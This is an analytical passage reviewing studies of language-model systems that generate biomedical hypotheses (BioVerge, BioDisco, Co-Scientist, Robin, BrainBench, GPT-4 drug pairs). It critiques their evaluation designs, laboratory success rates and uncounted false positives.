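In *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the checker is a language model with access to a database. The study gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of concepts, along with tools for searching older relations and papers. One module proposes a relation and describes it. Another searches for evidence, comments on the proposal and scores it from 0 to 100. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the proposal goes back for revision. The two modules share a record of everything done so far in one version and keep separate records in the other.

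The test used 177 diabetes relations that first appeared in 2024. For each one, the model had to choose among 12 types of relation, with no option for "no relation". The table shows how often it chose the recorded type.

| Method | Threshold 30 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | 33% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| Separate records | 26% | 26% | 23% | 18% |

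Without the evaluating module, the model chose the recorded type 34% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation notably improves performance, but they base this on the threshold of 50, where the gain was eight pairs. At the other three thresholds, self-evaluation made no difference or slightly worsened the results. With separate records, a strict evaluator led to worse answers than a lenient one. The simplest use of outside knowledge worked best. GPT-4o-mini reached 43% when the researchers put relevant articles in the prompt and used no agents.

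An example from the paper shows how self-evaluation can fail. The model generated the hypothesis that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy through oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells. The evaluating module searched for articles connecting heavy metals to the disease and found none. A broader search returned five articles, on subjects including cancer, kidney damage, worms and algae. The module reported that none of them linked heavy metals to the eye disease, but it rated the hypothesis plausible and novel and gave it 75 out of 100. It treated the lack of evidence as a sign of novelty and barely counted it against the hypothesis.

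*BioDisco* describes a larger team of agents. Some gather papers and graph links, one writes hypotheses, and a critic rates each hypothesis on the four criteria that Qi and colleagues used. Other agents then look for more evidence and revise the text, for up to three rounds. None of the criteria measures truth, so a hypothesis can score better each round and still be false.

The researchers tested the system on 300 pairs from TruthHypo. They left out pairs with no relation because they wanted to generate plausible relationships rather than confirm that none existed. The system only had to get the direction of each relationship right, such as whether a chemical raises or lowers a gene's activity. It did so for 90% of the chemical-gene pairs, 82% of the disease-gene pairs and 83% of the gene-gene pairs.

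Those scores may also depend on access to the answers. The agents could search papers published up to December 2024, and TruthHypo took its test relations from papers published from January 2024 onward. The default model, GPT-4.1, had training data up to June 2024. The system may therefore have found some of the relations in those papers or learned them in training, in which case part of the test measured recall of published findings instead of prediction. A rerun on all 2,024 pairs would measure both how many real relations the agents predict and how many negative pairs their critic rejects, if it used an older model, ended the literature search at the end of 2023 and allowed "no relation" as an answer.

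## Do laboratory successes show that language models can generate good hypotheses?

Language models have generated several hypotheses that later held up in laboratory experiments, and these successes are the best argument against calling such models generally unfit for discovery. They show that a model, usually working with experts, can produce an idea worth testing, but they reveal much less about how many bad ideas it produces, because laboratories have tested only a small fraction of the models' proposals. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) acknowledges the confirmed findings but calls the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

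### Twelve drug pairs from GPT-4

The simplest of these experiments also has the clearest count of failures. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for new pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, without harming MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They wanted the pairs to be synergistic if possible, meaning that the two drugs together do more than the stronger one alone. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug, and both had to be affordable and easy to obtain.

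GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs, including treatments for malaria, high cholesterol and alcoholism, and the researchers tested all 12. They found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other scientists had already tested several of the individual drugs on MCF7.

The measure of success was the "highest single agent" score, which is essentially

$$\text{score} = \text{average over doses of } \big[E_{AB} - \max(E_A, E_B)\big]$$

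where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the effects of each drug alone and $E_{AB}$ is the effect of both together. A positive score means that the pair did better than its stronger member. GPT-4 also chose the controls, which were two pairs that it expected to work and two that it expected to be harmless. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose these themselves.

| Pair | Score in the cancer cells |
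|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | 2.49 |
| *Positive control:* doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | 1.02 |
| Furosemide and mebendazole | 0.72 |
| Disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine | 0.60 |
| Four more GPT-4 pairs | −1.36 to −2.21 |
| *Positive control:* fulvestrant and palbociclib | −2.59 |
| Three more GPT-4 pairs | −2.61 to −4.84 |
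| *Negative controls* | −3.85 and −9.25 |

Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, three beat both positive controls, and nine beat the weaker positive control, which itself scored below zero. The number of successes therefore depends heavily on the criterion. The effects were small, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues describe the pairs with positive scores as additive.

The study's main gap is that it included no random pairs of drugs, so nobody knows how often such a pair would score positive. The two negative controls are too few to show this. Even if the controls had been as likely to succeed as GPT-4's pairs, there would have been about a 40% chance that all five successes were GPT-4's pairs. Toxicity was also common, with 12 of the 18 non-control drugs harming MCF7 cells when tested alone.

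In a second round, the researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and it proposed four new pairs, three of which had positive scores. With so few pairs, a second round at least this good would happen about 28% of the time by chance, so the result may not show that GPT-4 learned from the summary. The researchers also retested three of the first five successes, and all three had positive scores again. They did not retest the top pair, itraconazole and atenolol.

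GPT-4's explanation for that top pair was wrong. It proposed that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole does this to fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, a substance that mammalian cells do not make. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4 correctly answered that mammalian cells do not make ergosterol. The experiment supports the pair, but the reason for its effect is unknown. A check that rejected hypotheses with unsupported steps might therefore have discarded the pair with the highest score.

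### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents, all running on the company's Gemini model, to propose hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested some of its ideas for treating acute myeloid leukemia (an aggressive blood cancer) and liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver).

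| Task | Who chose what to test | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukemia | Oncologists, from 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 | 3 inhibited leukemia cells |
| Leukemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | Experts, from a ranked list | 3 | 1 inhibited leukemia cells |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Experts, from the top-ranked ideas | 3 | Drugs for 2 reduced fibrosis in miniature lab-grown livers |

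The successes in the first row are weak evidence of originality. The oncologists favored candidates that already had supporting laboratory evidence, and one of the three successes, binimetinib, had already been tested in a clinical trial in leukemia patients, where it showed limited benefit in those whose disease had resisted earlier treatment. The new part of Co-Scientist's proposal was to give it to newly treated patients instead.

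The second row is a better test because the researchers told the system to avoid drugs with earlier evidence in this disease. The one success was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Other scientists had studied IRE1α in leukemia, but not KIRA6. The table below shows the amount of KIRA6 needed to produce half of the maximum effect in each cell line, so a lower number means greater sensitivity.

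| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells. But the control cells were more sensitive than two of the four leukemia lines, so KIRA6 was selective only against some kinds of leukemia. The failures of the other two drugs are also less certain than they appear, because the researchers report little effect on MOLM-13, which was also the line least sensitive to KIRA6.

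Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the researchers tested seven. The preprint of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) lists the result for each in two leukemia cell lines. Five combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two were synergistic in both, and one was synergistic in neither. A report of "synergistic combinations" could therefore mean two successes if a combination has to work in both lines, or six if it only has to work in one.

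In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not published it. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. The result is impressive because the system had to rank the right idea above its own alternatives. However, the test covered only one question, and the scientists who posed it knew that it had an interesting answer.

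Expert ratings add little to the laboratory evidence. Experts ranked the output of four AI systems from best to worst on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the leukemia work to show how to word such a claim. The evidence supports saying that Co-Scientist proposed candidates and that selected ones worked against specific cells in a dish, in tests guided by experts, but not that the system discovered new treatments for leukemia.

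### Robin and macular degeneration

A language model did more of the selection in Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to study. It chose to look for drugs that help a layer of cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs or drug combinations.

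A language model ranked these candidates by comparing them two at a time, and the researchers tested the top ones. The best in the first round was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Even the number of drugs tested is uncertain. Ghareeb and colleagues write that they tested five candidates in the first round, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at ten. The preprint lists 21 compounds, two of which were used together as one candidate, which fits ten candidates in each round. Together, the two accounts name three promising drugs, the third being an experimental compound called KL001. The success rate might therefore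 be 15% (three of 20) or 20% (three of 15), or higher if other drugs also had some effect.

The size of the main effect is also uncertain. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analyzed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The scientist also corrected for background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this signal was minimal, so the correction doesn't explain the gap. Ripasudil helped in both analyses. Rodriques and colleagues report that later experiments included cells taken more directly from human eyes.

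The idea has the same structure as Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, with a ROCK inhibitor as A, phagocytosis as B and dry macular degeneration as C. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor, improves phagocytosis in these eye cells, so the link from A to B was already known for one such drug. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed using them to treat the dry form by improving phagocytosis.

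The experiments found that a second drug also increased phagocytosis, which is the link from A to B. They did not test whether more phagocytosis helps patients, which is the link from B to C. The researchers measured how well the cells engulfed fluorescent beads, although Robin's proposed test used fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells.

The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* quotes a researcher on critics who called the idea "obvious in retrospect". The team conceded that the idea was not yet a bold leap. An obvious idea can still be useful if nobody has acted on it, which is why Swanson looked for such links. *Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on the same day in May 2026. Nature Asia reports that, according to Robin's developers, its proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

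Robin also provides some evidence about how consistent experts, who usually choose between hypotheses, are in their choices. When experts saw the same two hypotheses a second time, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the language model that ranked Robin's hypotheses. On average, about seven of the model's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. However, the researchers had used the experts' own choices to write the model's instructions, and agreement with experts does not show that the model's choices were right.

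### Choosing between two abstracts

The BrainBench test offers a different kind of support, with far more cases than any laboratory could run. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Experts wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the original.

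The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for the 171 human experts. The experts' score rose to only 66.2% on the questions where they rated their own expertise highest. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})\right)$$

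BioGPT's training minimizes this same sum. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence.

Every model was more accurate when the perplexity gap was larger. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues therefore call the models well calibrated. This property is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because a perplexity gap is not a probability. A researcher could still improve accuracy by keeping only the choices with large gaps.

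A forced choice also removes the lean toward yes. Suppose that a model's tendency to accept a claim is the sum of e, which reflects what it knows about the claim, and b, a general lean toward yes. When it judges one claim at a time, it says yes whenever e + b is above zero, so a large enough b produces a yes every time. When it has to choose between two claims, it picks the first if

$$e_1 + b > e_2 + b$$

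and b cancels out. A model that would print "yes" to both claims if asked about them separately can therefore still choose correctly between them, as long as it knows more in favor of the true one. An always-yes program has no such knowledge to fall back on and would score 50%.

BrainBench is therefore good evidence that language models can hold useful information about unpublished results, including information that might not appear in their written answers. Models tuned for conversation did worse than the versions without that tuning, which is another reason to record probabilities instead of asking a chatbot for its opinion.

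One of the two abstracts is always right, which is the advantage of the design but also its main limitation as a guide to discovery, because a model never has to recognize that both are wrong. Scientists had also already picked the question, designed the experiment and obtained a result worth publishing. In an open-ended search, a true relation must be picked out from many false ones. If the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a model that chooses correctly between two options 81.4% of the time would rank one true claim above all 99 false ones only about 13% of the time, though this is still far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

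It is also unclear what the models have learned. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods too. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backward also did well on BrainBench. A high score therefore doesn't require anything like a scientist's reading of the experiment, and may partly reflect statistical patterns in how neuroscientists write abstracts.

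### The failures that nobody counted

The laboratory studies can't establish a false-positive rate, because they don't count the wrong ideas that a system rejected or that nobody tested. For example, oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 leukemia drug candidates for testing, and three worked. The precision of the whole list could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 25 works, to 93%, if all of them do. It is probably lower than the 60% success rate among the tested drugs, since the oncologists were trying to pick the best ones. The oncologists also deserve some of the credit for that rate. They might have found a few drugs that inhibit leukemia cells among 30 approved drugs chosen at random, but nobody ran that comparison.

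Researchers had also made choices before these lists existed. By February 2025, users had given Co-Scientist 203 research goals, but the *Nature* paper describes laboratory work on three problems. Robin proposed treatments for ten diseases besides macular degeneration, and Ghareeb and colleagues report no experiments on those. A team that tested a model's ideas and found nothing would also have had more trouble publishing.

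A list of fixed length protects against the fault that BioGPT showed. A system that must select 30 drugs from the 2,300 on Google's list of approved drugs can't accept nearly all of them. Even if all 30 were wrong, its false-positive rate would be only about 1.3%. But its precision would be zero, so a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a useful list. These systems should be judged by whether their top-ranked ideas are better than those a laboratory could get in some other way.

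A fair experiment would test four groups in one batch: the model's top choices, the experts' choices, drugs picked at random, and drugs the model ranked low. The people running the tests would not know which drug came from which group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 10%, researchers would need about 60 drugs in each group, five times as many as in the first round of the GPT-4 study.

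### When a short list is worth testing anyway

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that a laboratory can benefit from a list that is mostly wrong. If 10% of the ideas on a list are right and a laboratory tests 20 of them, it will find two true leads on average and has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Scientists have always tested ideas that turned out to be wrong, and if a laboratory can run only 20 tests, the false positives it never tests do it no harm.

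Whether the list pays for itself depends on costs. Let c be the cost of one test, V the value of a true lead, F the cost of producing and filtering the list, and n the number of ideas tested. Testing is worthwhile if the precision p satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{V} + \frac{F}{nV}$$

Suppose that a test costs $5,000, a true lead is worth $100,000 to the laboratory, and experts spend $10,000 worth of time choosing 20 ideas. Testing all 20 breaks even if 5.5% of the ideas are right. If each test costs $50,000 instead, more than half have to be right.

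Existing drugs suit this approach because their safety is partly known and testing them on cells is fairly quick. But Zitnik notes that biomedical tests are generally slow and expensive, and that each gives only part of the answer.

The test also has to be accurate, or many of the ideas that pass will be false leads. If 10 out of 100 ideas are true leads (a precision of 10%), a test that detects 90% of the true leads and wrongly passes 10% of the false ones would pass nine of each, so half of the apparent successes would be false. Repeating the test on the ideas that passed would remove most of the false ones, as long as the errors were random.

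A model's ideas must also do better than the ones a laboratory would otherwise test. A laboratory that tests 20 of a model's ideas gives up 20 tests of its own, so a 10% success rate is a loss if its scientists' ideas usually succeed 20% of the time. Using several models may add fewer new ideas than expected, because their suggestions can overlap. When Abdel-Rehim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two other models, the models combined drugs in different ways but kept choosing many of the same ones.

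A list with a few true leads can justify a round of cheap cell experiments, but a clinical trial needs much stronger evidence for the particular drug. Binimetinib, for example, was effective against three of the four leukemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, yet it had already shown limited benefit on its own in a clinical trial.
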